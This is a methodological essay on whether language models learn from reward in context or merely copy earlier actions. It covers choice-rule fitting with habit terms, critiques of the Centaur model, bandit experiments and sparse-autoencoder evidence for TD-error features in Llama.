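Fitting a temperature to each baseline is a small example of a method that psychologists use to study choices by people and animals. The researcher proposes several formulas for how an agent chooses, adjusts each formula's parameters to fit the recorded choices as well as possible, and compares how well the formulas predict those choices. This method needs no control prompt, so it works on existing data. But it can compare only the formulas the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a formula for habit, an agent that ignores rewards can look like one that learns from them.

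### A choice rule with a weight for habit

Researchers usually score each formula by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the sum of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the formula assigned to the action the agent took. A lower NLL means a better fit. With two options, a formula that assigns each a probability of 0.5 scores ln 2 = 0.693 nats per choice, while one that always assigns the agent's action a probability of 0.8 scores 0.223.

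The softmax rule for the four choices between A and B used only values. With a repetition term, it becomes:

P(a) = exp[βQ(a) + κC(a)] / Σ exp[βQ(b) + κC(b)]

The sum runs over the available actions b. C(a) is 1 if a was the agent's last action in the same state and 0 otherwise, though it can also be a count or a running average of past choices. β is still the weight on values, while κ sets how strongly the agent tends to repeat itself regardless of reward. An agent with a negative κ tends to alternate. The rule describes a pure copier when β is 0 and an ordinary value learner when κ is 0.

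Suppose the copper and silver machines both pay 1 point every time, and an agent picks copper ten times in a row out of habit. A value learner starts both estimates at 0. Copper's estimate rises with every point while silver's stays at 0, so the model assigns copper a higher probability on each choice. With a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 3, its NLL for the ten choices is 1.37, compared with 6.93 for a coin toss. A researcher who fitted only this model would conclude that the agent had learned from reward. A pure copier with κ = 3 fits slightly better, with an NLL of 1.13.

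The difference of 0.24 nats is too small to show which formula fits better, because both predict copper throughout. If copper then gives no reward twice in a row, the value learner's probability for copper falls to 0.68, while the copier's stays at 0.95. If the agent picks copper again, that choice adds 0.39 nats to the value learner's score and 0.05 to the copier's, a bigger difference than the first ten choices produced together.

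The opposite mistake is also possible, because a successful learner's choices become repetitive and a formula with only a repetition term may fit them well. The researcher should fit the full rule and two reduced versions, one with β fixed at 0 and one with κ fixed at 0. The increase in NLL when β is fixed at 0 measures how much the values help predict choices when the formula already accounts for habit.

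The full rule includes both reduced versions as special cases, so it fits the same data at least as well as either one. The comparison is therefore more convincing on runs the researcher didn't use for fitting, where unnecessary parameters can make predictions worse. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* cuts a value-learning model from five parameters to three for this reason.

### Llama's choices in the Two-Step Task

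Demircan and colleagues compared models in this way on Llama's own choices. In their Two-Step Task, Llama's first move led to a state called apple or orange and always gave 0 points, so all the points came from its second move. In each of 100 runs of 30 episodes, a random policy made the choices for the first 7 episodes to give Llama some varied experience to learn from. The researchers then sampled each choice from Llama's probabilities.

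| Model | What it uses | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Immediate and later rewards (γ = 0.99) | 2,729 |
| Myopic Q-learning | Immediate rewards only (γ = 0) | 2,864 |
| Repetition | How often each action was picked in the same state | 5,745 |

Over all 6,000 choices (100 runs of 60), guessing at random would score 6,000 × 0.693 = 4,159 nats. Excluding the random episodes leaves 4,600 choices and lowers the chance score to 3,188 nats. Demircan and colleagues describe fitting the models to actions that Llama performed, which suggests that the totals exclude the random episodes. Q-learning beats chance either way, but the geometric mean of its probability for the action taken is 0.63 if the score covers 6,000 choices and 0.55 if it covers 4,600.

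The first choice in an episode always gives 0 points, so the myopic Q-learning model values both directions equally and picks each with probability 0.50. At the second choice there are no later rewards to discount, so both Q-learning models learn the same values. If they also had the same learning rate and temperature, the whole gap of 135 nats between them must come from the first choices. Averaged over the 2,300 first choices that Llama made, the gap is 0.059 nats per choice, which is the difference between a probability of 0.50 and one of 0.53.

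Q-learning predicted Llama's first choice barely better than chance. This matters because only the first choice requires value to spread back from a later state, as in TD learning. Fitting a separate temperature to each model could change this estimate, because the myopic model's temperature could then be fitted to the second choices alone.

Demircan and colleagues averaged the NLL within each run and compared the two models with a paired t-test. Q-learning fit better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001). But a t of 3.40 from 100 runs means the average difference is only about a third of the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, the myopic model would fit better in roughly 37 of the 100 runs.

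### Why the repetition baseline was weak

The repetition model's score of 5,745 was worse than chance, which Demircan and colleagues present as evidence that Llama didn't simply repeat action patterns. But if the model's repetition weight, κ, is free to be zero, the model can't do worse than chance on the data used to fit it, because κ = 0 gives every action a probability of 0.5. The score therefore means that κ wasn't free to be zero or that the fitting went wrong.

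Raw counts could produce a score like this. Suppose the repetition model puts the number of times Llama has picked each action straight into a softmax. After ten lefts and four rights, it gives right a probability of 0.0025. If Llama then goes right, that choice adds about 6 nats, nearly as much as nine choices predicted at 50%. This is only an illustration, but whatever the cause, beating this baseline is weak evidence about whether Llama tends to repeat itself.

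Demircan and colleagues tuned the Q-learning model to Llama more than they tuned the look-up model. They averaged the Q-learning model's TD error over the last four moves because that window gave a good fit to Llama's behaviour and internal activity. Q-learning beat the look-up model, but this doesn't show how a repetition model with a fitted weight would have done.

Some of Q-learning's success could also be due to habit. The sample prompts contain no negative points, so repeating an action tends to raise its estimated value, as in the copper example. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model, because pretrained language models tend to repeat themselves. They could fit this combined model to the choices they already have and measure how much worse it fits when β is fixed at 0.

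Llama scored significantly above chance, which is better evidence against pure repetition. A model that only repeated actions from the random episodes would not tend to settle on the better routes. Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse at the task, and the reinforcement learning models predicted their choices less accurately than Llama's.

### Centaur and the choices of people

Researchers disagree about the same question for Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each prompt contains one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and any points. Centaur is tested on predicting the next choice of someone who wasn't in the training data. This is an action-prediction test with a person as the agent, but Centaur's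 weights, unlike Llama's, were trained for the task.

Centaur usually predicts choices better than cognitive models designed for a particular experiment. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists published results for the human two-step tasks, on which Demircan and colleagues based theirs. Centaur's NLL is 0.50 nats per choice, compared with 0.60 for the specialised model and 0.69 for chance.

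A model can score well by picking up people's habits. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the choice history when they tested Centaur. Centaur still beat specialised models when the prompt contained no psychological task, and it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the choice history. They concluded that much of its advantage came from sequential dependencies, meaning that people's choices depend on their earlier choices.

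In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for the four tasks in which Centaur predicts people best. These were a bandit with related options, a judgement based on several cues, a gardening game and a reinforcement learning task with several goals.

| Prompt | What it contained | Centaur's result |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The full log of what the person saw, chose and earned | Better than the specialised models in all four tasks |
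| Misleading instructions | The full log, after an order to always answer J | Better than the specialised models in all four tasks |
| Choices only | The person's choices, with no other text | Better than the specialised models in two of the four tasks |

In the first two conditions, Centaur also beat Llama without fine-tuning in two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

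The first two conditions are weak tests of whether a model learns from reward, because the rewards are still in the log. In the gardening game, for example, the log still records that a person got 0 points for rejecting a tree and would have got 50 for planting it. A model can work out the task from entries like that. It also isn't surprising that Centaur didn't obey the misleading instruction, since the person in the log makes other choices as well as J, and Centaur was trained to predict people.

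Only the third condition removes the rewards. Centaur's success there shows that the next choice can be predicted partly from habits, such as repeating, alternating or favouring one key, even without a description of the task. Beating a specialised model is therefore not good evidence that Centaur uses information about the task or its rewards. A specialised model with a poor repetition term, or none, could lose to any model that captures these habits.

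In all four tasks, Centaur still predicted choices significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so its success without the rewards doesn't show that it ignores them when they are present. The difference in performance between the original prompt and the one containing only the choices is the closest measure here of the rewards' effect, but it also includes the effects of the instructions, the stimuli and the unfamiliar format.

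### What happens when the content disappears

Oh and Gobet, who weren't among Centaur's developers, answered part of this criticism with a larger set of tests. They fine-tuned smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts in 27 experiments, using eight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

R = (ln k − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

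Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the chance score. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model falls to chance.

Without instructions, R averaged 0.84. Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a list of possible actions and replaced each trial's details with placeholders such as "some points" or "a shape". This kept the layout of the text, much like the "[hidden] points" control for the grid world, but R fell to −0.12. With only the choice history and the list of actions, it was −0.26. They concluded that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough to explain the models' accuracy. In their view, Xie and Zhu's finding holds for the two sequential tasks in which they tested it, but not on average.

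This is strong evidence that the models use the content of the trials. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the placeholders replaced both the stimuli and the feedback. In a categorisation task, the model loses the shape it has to categorise as well as the feedback.

The negative values of R mean that the models predicted worse than chance. For example, if a model predicting between two options scores 0.53 nats with the full prompt, an R of −0.12 means 0.71 nats, slightly worse than chance. Missing information alone can't explain this, because a predictor with no information can still match chance by giving each option a probability of 0.5. The models were apparently too confident when given prompts unlike the ones they had trained on. So part of the drop probably comes from disruption, which is also a problem with random rewards in the grid world.

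Training separate models would avoid this problem. One model would learn from the full logs, a second from logs with the rewards masked, and a third from the choices alone. Each would then be tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and the performance gap between the first two would estimate how much the rewards improve prediction. The third would show how well habit alone predicts choices. Oh and Gobet's tests can't show this, because a model that needs the full text to predict well may have learned to rely on it even where the choices would have been enough.

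They also shuffled the earlier trials in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects. The trials were independent and gave no feedback, and shuffling them hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. This is evidence against the models simply repeating the latest choice, since shuffling would then have changed their predictions, but not against them copying the most common choice.

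Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of Centaur in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They argue that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a system works as people do. They gave other language models retrieved information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on the task. These models predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant.

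That is fair, but it doesn't distinguish learning from copying. Two models with the same NLL might both use the rewards, both copy, or do different things, and a non-significant difference may only mean the test was too small to detect one. The result does make a good fit weaker evidence for any particular mechanism, since models with quite different training can achieve it.

### Testing the method on simulated agents

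A researcher can test a comparison on simulated agents whose rule is known, a check called model recovery. The researcher simulates pure copiers and pure learners, fits both formulas to each agent's choices, and counts how often the correct formula gets the better score.

Suppose a copier repeats its last choice 80 per cent of the time, whatever it earned. A learner repeats its last choice 80 per cent of the time after a win and switches 80 per cent of the time after a loss. The repetition formula has one free number, the probability of repeating. The reward formula also has one, the probability of staying after a win and switching after a loss. With plenty of data, the NLL per choice would be:

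| Simulated agent | Formula | Both machines pay 50 per cent of the time | Both pay 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Repetition | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Copier | Reward | 0.693 | 0.573 |
| Learner | Repetition | 0.693 | 0.573 |
| Learner | Reward | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The wrong formula predicts choices no better than chance when the machines pay out half the time, but much better when they pay out 90 per cent of the time, because an agent that nearly always wins will usually stay with the same machine under either rule. If the machines always pay out, the copier and the learner behave identically and cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

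Both formulas predict staying after a win, so which one fits better depends on the choices after losses. A run of 60 choices with a 90 per cent win rate contains about six losses. If there are exactly six, a copier will stay after fewer than three of them in 1.7 per cent of runs, and the reward formula will wrongly fit better. In another 8.2 per cent, the copier will stay after exactly three, and the formulas will fit equally well. The comparison therefore fails to identify the copier in about one run in ten.

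*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* contains half of such a check. It simulates a value learner in a bandit with one reversal, using a learning rate of 0.5, an inverse temperature of 2.5 and 32 random seeds, and fits a repetition model to the choices. The repetition model predicted the choices reasonably well, even though the learner had no repetition term. Even without that term, a learner whose estimates stayed at the true values of 0.8 and 0.2 would choose the better machine 82 per cent of the time and so repeat its last choice about 70 per cent of the time. The missing half would be to simulate copiers and test how well the value-learning model fits their choices.

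The simulated agents should also include some that both learn from reward and repeat past actions. If a researcher simulates agents with β = 2 and κ = 1, fitting the model to their choices should recover values close to these. If it often returns values like β = 3 and κ = 0, the researcher can't use the data to separate learning from repetition, even when the overall fit is good.

An agent that follows neither formula, such as one that looks up its best episode, is also worth adding. Comparing only the two formulas would always favor one of them, so this agent would be classified as a learner or a copier. Including it lets the researcher check whether the winning formula fits this agent noticeably worse than it fits agents that really follow that formula.

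For the Two-Step Task, the check would use the same 100 runs, each with 7 random episodes followed by 23 that a copier chooses. The researcher would match the copier's rate of repetition to Llama's, fit the same Q-learning model, and see how close its score comes to 2,729. The score would probably be worse. The four routes are equally likely, so the best one appears at least once in the 7 random episodes in about 87 per cent of runs, and Q-learning should predict poorly when a copier then settles on a worse route. But if Q-learning scored about as well on the copiers as on Llama, its score on Llama would no longer be evidence of learning from reward.

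## Testing models that choose their own actions

In the Two-Step Task, Llama chose its own actions after the first seven episodes and received the resulting rewards, which made this a closed-loop test. Such a test can show whether a model earns more as its history grows, which an action-prediction test can't. But if the experimenter alters the rewards as a control, the model may choose different actions, and the two prompts will then differ in actions as well as rewards.

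### How a small effect of reward can grow

Suppose a model plays the copper and silver machines, one of which pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. It picks its first machine at random. If it wins the first play, it stays with that machine for the rest of the run. If it loses, it switches to the other machine and stays there.

With true rewards, this model settles on the better machine in 80 per cent of runs, whichever machine it tries first. If the experimenter replaces the rewards with coin tosses, the figure is 50 per cent. The gap is 30 percentage points at both the second choice and the hundredth. The model used only one reward and copied its own earlier choices for the last 98, but the lasting gap could easily be mistaken for continued learning from reward.

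### Freezing the history

To fix this, the experimenter can stop the game and make several copies of the log, changing only the rewards. The experimenter then asks the model for one more choice in each copy, records the probability of each action, and discards the answers so that they can't affect later entries. This restores the identical-action control. In the example, changing the rewards would alter the model's second choice but not its hundredth.

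Testing a model that chooses its own actions also answers a different question from an action-prediction test, because there is no reason for such a model to repeat the choices of an agent that ignored its rewards.

A frozen history can't show whether the model would have explored enough to find the good options. It may also be a history the model would never produce. The experimenter can avoid the second problem by freezing logs from the model's own play, but in those logs the most common action is often also the best-rewarded one, so a model that copies would make the same choice as one that learns from reward.

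Models tend to settle on a few actions early. Schmied and colleagues let Gemma 2 models play 64 bandits with ten buttons for 50 steps each. The models tried about a quarter of the buttons when they didn't write out their reasoning. When they did, the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40 per cent, and the 9- and 27-billion versions tried 65 per cent. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also stopped trying new buttons after a while.

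### Copying the commonest action

Schmied and colleagues constructed histories that avoid this problem, in which one button repeats after 2 to 10 random choices. They use the term frequency bias for a tendency to pick the most common action even when it has earned little reward. As copying would predict, the 2-billion-parameter model picked the frequent action 96 per cent of the time and became more certain as the repeats increased, with a correlation of −0.67 between the number of repeats and the entropy of its choice.

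The 27-billion-parameter model's figure of 14 per cent is close to the roughly 10 per cent expected from choosing among ten buttons at random, so little frequency bias remains. The model's uncertainty rose with the number of repeats (a correlation of 0.61). Copying should have made it more certain, and a value learner would have little reason to become less certain after seeing more results. The repeats may have pushed the better results so far back in the prompt that the model used them less reliably.

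The larger model mostly chose the best-rewarded button, which suggests learning from reward, but the shortest histories allow another explanation. If a history starts with two different buttons and then repeats the second, the prompt contains only one other button. A model that avoids the repeated button and picks another from the prompt would look greedy without using the rewards. That strategy is less likely to look greedy in histories that start with ten random choices, because they contain six or seven different buttons on average.

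Scoring the longer histories separately would therefore help. A stronger test would swap the rewards of two buttons and keep the choices the same, but Schmied and colleagues don't report doing this. Their 25,000 passes through each model also came from only 25 starting histories, five for each of five repeated buttons, although a gap between 96 and 14 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

They then fine-tuned the 2-billion model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning before each choice, and the training changed its weights to favour reasoning that led to higher rewards. Afterwards, the share of frequent answers fell from 96 to 67 per cent. In histories with at most 10 repeats, it fell from 70 to 35 per cent, while the share of answers that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8 to 35 per cent.

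Greedy answers make up the remainder, so their share rose only from about 22 to 30 per cent. Most of the fall in copying therefore came from the model choosing buttons that were neither the most common nor the best rewarded, probably because the training encouraged exploration. Copying can fall with only a small rise in the use of past rewards, so an experimenter should report the shares of copied, greedy and other answers.

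In their 2025 preprint, Schmied and colleagues concluded that frequency bias comes from supervised pretraining, in which a model learns to continue existing text. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they were more cautious and added limited capability as a possible cause. Their caution seems right, because the 27-billion-parameter model also learned by continuing text and shows very little of the bias.

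### When a filter uses the reward

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) turned text classification into a closed-loop bandit problem. In one of their tasks, Banking77, a model reads a bank customer's question, picks one of 77 categories, and is told only whether it was right. The question, guess and feedback can then go into the prompt for later questions. Monea and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test questions, so the model couldn't just repeat its answer to an identical question.

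The experiments used three kinds of prompt. Naive kept all of the model's past guesses, and Naive+ kept only the correct ones. Stochastic also kept only correct guesses, but included each one with a probability of 10 per cent, so the examples changed from one question to the next. Naive didn't learn effectively, but with Stochastic the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on Banking77 rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent.

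When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the feedback, accuracy was barely higher than with no past guesses in the prompt. The improvement therefore didn't come just from seeing more questions of the same kind or more of the model's own answers.

This doesn't show that the model used the feedback. In a prompt that contains only correct guesses, every entry has the same feedback, so the feedback adds no information. The model could do well by finding a similar earlier question and copying its category. The program that builds the prompt has already used the reward to leave out the mistakes. Song and colleagues make a similar point about another method that keeps only high-scoring attempts. They consider it closer to supervised learning from examples.

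Monea and colleagues argue that their method still differs from supervised learning because the model has to find the correct answers itself. That is a fair description of the model combined with the filter that removes failures from its prompt. Testing whether the model itself responds to reward requires a prompt that includes failures as well as successes.

The paper also tests prompts that include the failures. Naive didn't learn, as expected if the model were copying, because most of a weak model's early guesses are wrong and a copier would reproduce them. Stochastic still improved, though less than with successes alone. It hardly improved without feedback, so the models probably did use the feedback to some extent, and this is the paper's best evidence against pure copying.

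Even here, the histories may differ. A model that gets a few more answers right early has more correct categories to copy later, so a small effect of feedback could grow, as in the slot machine example. An experimenter could avoid this by saving one log of guesses and testing the model on three versions of it, with the feedback intact, hidden or inverted.

The result with inverted feedback is also less informative than it seems, because Qwen2.5-7B started at only 6.2 per cent accuracy on Banking77. A model that trusted the false feedback would favour wrong categories, so its accuracy should fall below the level without feedback, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy had almost no room to fall. Inverting only 10 per cent of the feedback didn't stop Stochastic from learning, so the method can tolerate occasional errors.

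In another test, Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with strings such as "label5". Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B still improved, although they reached lower accuracy when they had no correct examples to start from. The models therefore didn't depend entirely on the meanings of the names. But a model can copy "label5" from a similar question in the prompt as easily as a meaningful name, so this test doesn't rule out copying.

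### Gains from repeated attempts

A model that can try the same problem many times may eventually succeed without learning anything. In the Game of 24, which Song and colleagues used, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 6 per cent of the problems in one attempt, and 49 per cent at least once when given repeated attempts. It couldn't see its earlier attempts, so none of the 43-point gain came from learning.

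When the prompt included the earlier attempts and their scores, GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of the problems within 50 attempts. Repeated attempts alone can't explain this result, but avoiding old mistakes might. Every second attempt came with an instruction to produce something completely different from all the earlier ones. This could help even without scores, because the model would repeat fewer of its earlier answers.

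Song and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the scores and always asking for a different answer. The model did much worse than with the full method, even when they counted its best attempt so far. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the changed instructions may have caused part of the drop.

In another condition, every score was 0, as if every attempt had failed, and the model again did worse. Most complete attempts at the Game of 24 fail anyway, so zeroing the scores probably removed mainly information about the individual steps. The true scores could show, for example, that the first step was sound and the second made it impossible to reach 24.

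GPT-4.1 produced these scores itself, judging each step in a separate request, so replacing them with zeros also removes the results of that extra computation. The scores might have helped because they summarised this computation. If so, a written comment such as "24 is now out of reach" could have helped as much.

In ScienceWorld, the science-experiment task, the scores came from the environment instead. With Song and colleagues' main method, the best score so far eventually averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts. But the log of each attempt also recorded whether the task had succeeded. If that record stayed in the prompt, setting the scores to zero didn't remove all the reward information.

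Song and colleagues didn't test random or inverted scores. Inverting the scores of a fixed set of attempts would still rank the attempts, but in reverse order. If the model then built on the attempts that had really failed, this would be much stronger evidence that it follows the scores.

### Staying after a win and switching after a loss

An experimenter can get evidence about copying from a closed-loop log, even without altering rewards, by comparing each choice with the previous result. Staying after a win fits both copying and learning, as with the simulated copiers and learners. A copier also stays after a loss, so switching after a loss is evidence against copying.

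A model that chooses at random also switches after some losses, so the experimenter should subtract the rate of switching after wins from the rate after losses. If a model switches 30 per cent of the time after either result, the reward did not affect how often it switched. A positive difference shows that the last reward mattered, but not that the model estimates values, because staying after every win and switching after every loss would also produce one.

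Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had three models search for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model played 200 runs of 100 choices in every condition. Either both planets yielded gold 25 per cent of the time, or X yielded it 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. With the least random sampling settings, the models almost never switched planets after a win and rarely switched after a loss.

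| Model | Switches after a loss, equal planets | Switches after a loss, X better | Choices of X when X was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 3% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 10% | 96% |

Some of this persistence is reasonable. If a planet gives a reward on 75 per cent of visits, a good learner shouldn't leave it after a single loss. Four losses in a row would happen only 0.4 per cent of the time, so a model's response to a run of losses is more informative. Reversing the reward probabilities partway through would improve the test further.

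The models' success at choosing X is weak evidence of learning. They almost always chose X first, and X was always the better planet when the rewards differed. A model that copied its first choice 99 times would therefore have scored almost perfectly. Randomizing which planet gave the higher reward in each run would have fixed this.

Comparing the two conditions gives better evidence. With the least random settings, Gemini-2.5 chose Y 39 per cent of the time when the planets gave equal rewards, but only 2 per cent of the time when X gave more. Since it nearly always started with X and its choices varied little at random, the difference probably came from the rewards. Yet in 95 per cent of the runs with equal rewards, it chose the same planet at least 80 per cent of the time. This fits a model that responds to early rewards and then mostly repeats the same choice.

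Wang and colleagues explain the persistence with a value-learning model that has a low learning rate and a very high inverse temperature. They capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly all the estimates were close to that limit. Their model has no repetition term, but a rough calculation suggests it needs one.

When each planet gives gold 25 per cent of the time and finding gold counts as 1, the estimated value of a planet that a language model keeps visiting should be around 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is still 0, an inverse temperature of 5 gives only a 78 per cent chance of staying. The language models stayed after 91 to 97 per cent of losses. Wang and colleagues interpret the high estimates as a real tendency towards fixed choices, but they also suggest adding a repetition term to check whether their model is wrong.

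More random sampling produces more switches, but many of them are unrelated to reward. At the most random settings, when X was better, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51 per cent of losses and 32 per cent of wins. The difference was only 19 points, so the loss rate alone overstates how strongly the model responded to reward. About 2 per cent of its answers were invalid, and Wang and colleagues counted these as losses.

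### Models that reason before choosing

Poor results in a closed-loop test can come from too little exploration rather than a failure to learn from reward. Schmied and colleagues made models try every button once before choosing freely, and their results improved greatly. In the preprint, the 27-billion-parameter model then performed nearly as well as UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm. The models could often choose well once they had seen a reward from each button.

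In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploitation tasks, the model only has to use a given history to choose the best option. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, showed the most promise on these tasks, although Harris and Slivkins consider them too slow or expensive for many practical uses.

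They also gave models without this kind of reasoning access to tools or summaries of the history. This helped substantially on tasks of medium difficulty, but all the language models they studied still did worse than a simple linear regression, even when the relationship between the options and their payoffs wasn't linear.

A model that loses to a regression may be copying, or it may be using the rewards poorly. Testing whether a summary helps the model may be more informative. Schmied and colleagues used a summary that lists how often the model has chosen each option and each option's average reward. If this helps, the model may have had trouble combining the rewards rather than ignoring them. Replacing the log with the summary would also remove the action sequence, so the model could no longer copy it.

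Written reasoning also changes what the test measures. A model that calculates each option's average reward in its written reasoning and picks the highest has learned from the rewards, but this is different from the TD learning that Demircan and colleagues claim to have found inside Llama. The probability of the final choice also depends on the reasoning before it, so an experimenter has to sample many complete answers for each version of a frozen history and count the choices.

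A model's written working can't replace this test, because the model may not act on it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate UCB values, which add a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons the model has tried less often. Untried buttons get the highest priority. The model correctly calculated which button to choose in 87 per cent of cases. But in 64 per cent of those cases, it instead chose the best button among those it had already tried.

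## Checking the model's internal representations

When a model chooses an action without writing out any reasoning, the only record of how it chose is its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. Activations can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Late in a grid-world log, for example, a model could arrive at the same move by copying earlier actions, looking up the best episode or learning values, but only value learning requires an estimate of future reward.

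Activations that seem to encode a Q-value may instead encode a simpler quantity that rises and falls with it, or the model may compute the Q-value without using it. An experimenter has to rule out the simpler quantities, then change the activations and see whether the model's use of reward changes too.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

For each token, Llama 3 70B keeps a list of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's 80 layers reads this list and adds to its values. A single number often helps represent many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret.

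A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features. Each feature has a fixed direction and an activity that can't fall below zero. Suppose the list contained only the numbers 4 and 3, and two features had the directions (1, 2) and (2, −1). The SAE could write the list as 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (2, −1), giving the first feature an activity of 2 and the second an activity of 1. Training the SAE minimises

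‖h − h̃‖² + β × (sum of feature activities)

where h is the original list and h̃ is the SAE's reconstruction. The second term keeps most features at zero.

To lesion a feature, researchers set its activity to zero and put the resulting reconstruction back into the model. In the example, lesioning the first feature would leave (2, −1).

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every block and every task, using activations from the word just before each action. In the Two-Step Task and the grid world, each SAE had 16,384 features, but at most a few dozen were in use in any block. The researchers then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with Q-values and TD errors from a Q-learning model.

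### Features that resemble TD errors and Q-values

For the Two-Step Task, the SAEs were trained on 18,000 recordings of Llama playing three versions of the game. In two of the versions, either the rewards or the effects of the moves changed halfway through, which should produce large TD errors. The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34. Its correlation with the TD error was r = 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variation (r² = 0.34).

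In the runs that Demircan and colleagues plotted, this feature jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward and when a move led to an unexpected state. The jumps at unexpected states are more informative. The first move always gives 0 points, so a feature that tracked only the latest reward wouldn't respond to the state it led to. Llama's feature could still be a general signal of surprise. A TD error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse, whereas surprise is high in both cases. The paper doesn't compare the feature with surprise in this task.

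In the grid world, the features matched the Q-values of the agent that produced the log better than they matched three alternatives:

- values based only on immediate rewards
- values from a Q-learner trained on the random rewards
- values from the look-up model

In most blocks, the agent's TD errors also matched Llama's internal representations more closely than the other error signals did. Errors in predicting immediate rewards correlated highly too, which Demircan and colleagues took as a sign that Llama also learned the rewards.

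These comparisons are useful, but a model that ignores reward could pass them. Nearly every move in the true log has a reward of −1, so if Q-values start at 0, they mostly fall as the agent repeats its moves. Random rewards average 0, so values based on them fluctuate around 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on later rewards, the standard update gives a move that doesn't reach the goal a value of −(1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n tries, which is −0.65 after 10 tries and −0.88 after 20. This value depends only on how often the agent has made the move, and a model also needs that count to copy the most common action.

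Full Q-values also depend on the distance to the goal. Once the agent has learned the grid, its best move is worth 1 from a cell next to the goal, −0.01 from two moves away and −1.01 from three. These values are very close to 2 minus the distance. A model could work out that distance from the coordinates and the place where episodes end, so its representations could match Q-values better than they match immediate rewards even if it hasn't learned about rewards.

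The look-up comparison is weak for a different reason. Look-up values are either 0 or 1, and on the 7×7 grid they are 0 in nearly every cell, so a feature that varies gradually can't match them closely. As expected from this, the advantage of Q-values over look-up values was larger on this grid. Better comparisons would be the number of times the agent has taken each action in the current cell and the distance to the goal, but Demircan and colleagues report neither.

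### How much comes from selection or time

The correlation of 0.58 is probably inflated by luck, because it is the highest of up to about 2,400 candidates (up to about 30 features in use in each of 80 blocks). But luck alone probably doesn't explain it. If none of the features were related to TD errors, the highest correlation across 6,000 independent choices would be about 0.05. Choices in the same run aren't independent, but even if they contained only as much information as 100 independent observations, the highest would be about 0.35.

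Testing on held-out runs would show how much selecting the feature for its correlation inflates that correlation. The experimenter would choose the feature using half of the runs and measure its correlation in the other half, ideally with an SAE trained only on the first half. Demircan and colleagues used held-out runs only in their reward-free graph task, to test whether Llama's activations identified the nodes that connect different parts of the graph.

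Elapsed time is a more serious confound in the grid world. The TD error is an average over the entire history, so it changes smoothly, and it tends to shrink as the agent learns. Suppose it starts at −1 and its size falls by 63 per cent every 100 steps. Over 320 steps, a feature that rises at a constant rate would have a correlation of 0.93 with the TD error. The four features that Demircan and colleagues chose for lesions in the grid world had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error.

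A partial correlation estimates how much of the match would remain if time were held constant. For a feature f, a TD error d and a step number t, the formula is:

r(f,d given t) = [r(f,d) − r(f,t) r(d,t)] / √([1 − r(f,t)²][1 − r(d,t)²])

If the feature and the TD error correlate at 0.75 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with the step number, their partial correlation controlling for step number is (0.75 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.31. The analysis should also control for the agent's cell, since distance from the goal affects the Q-values. Demircan and colleagues report no partial correlations. In the Two-Step Task, they averaged the TD error over only four moves and changed the game midway, so a steady drift explains less of the correlation. The 0.58 correlation there may be better evidence than the higher ones from the grid.

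### Lesions and what they can damage

Setting the block 34 feature to zero made Llama significantly worse at the Two-Step Task, and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. Demircan and colleagues also lesioned the feature in that block least correlated with the TD error, which did not make the choices less likely under Q-learning. In the grid world, they lesioned four features in four different blocks, all from block 40 onwards, to get a stronger effect. Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agent's moves, while lesioning weakly correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect.

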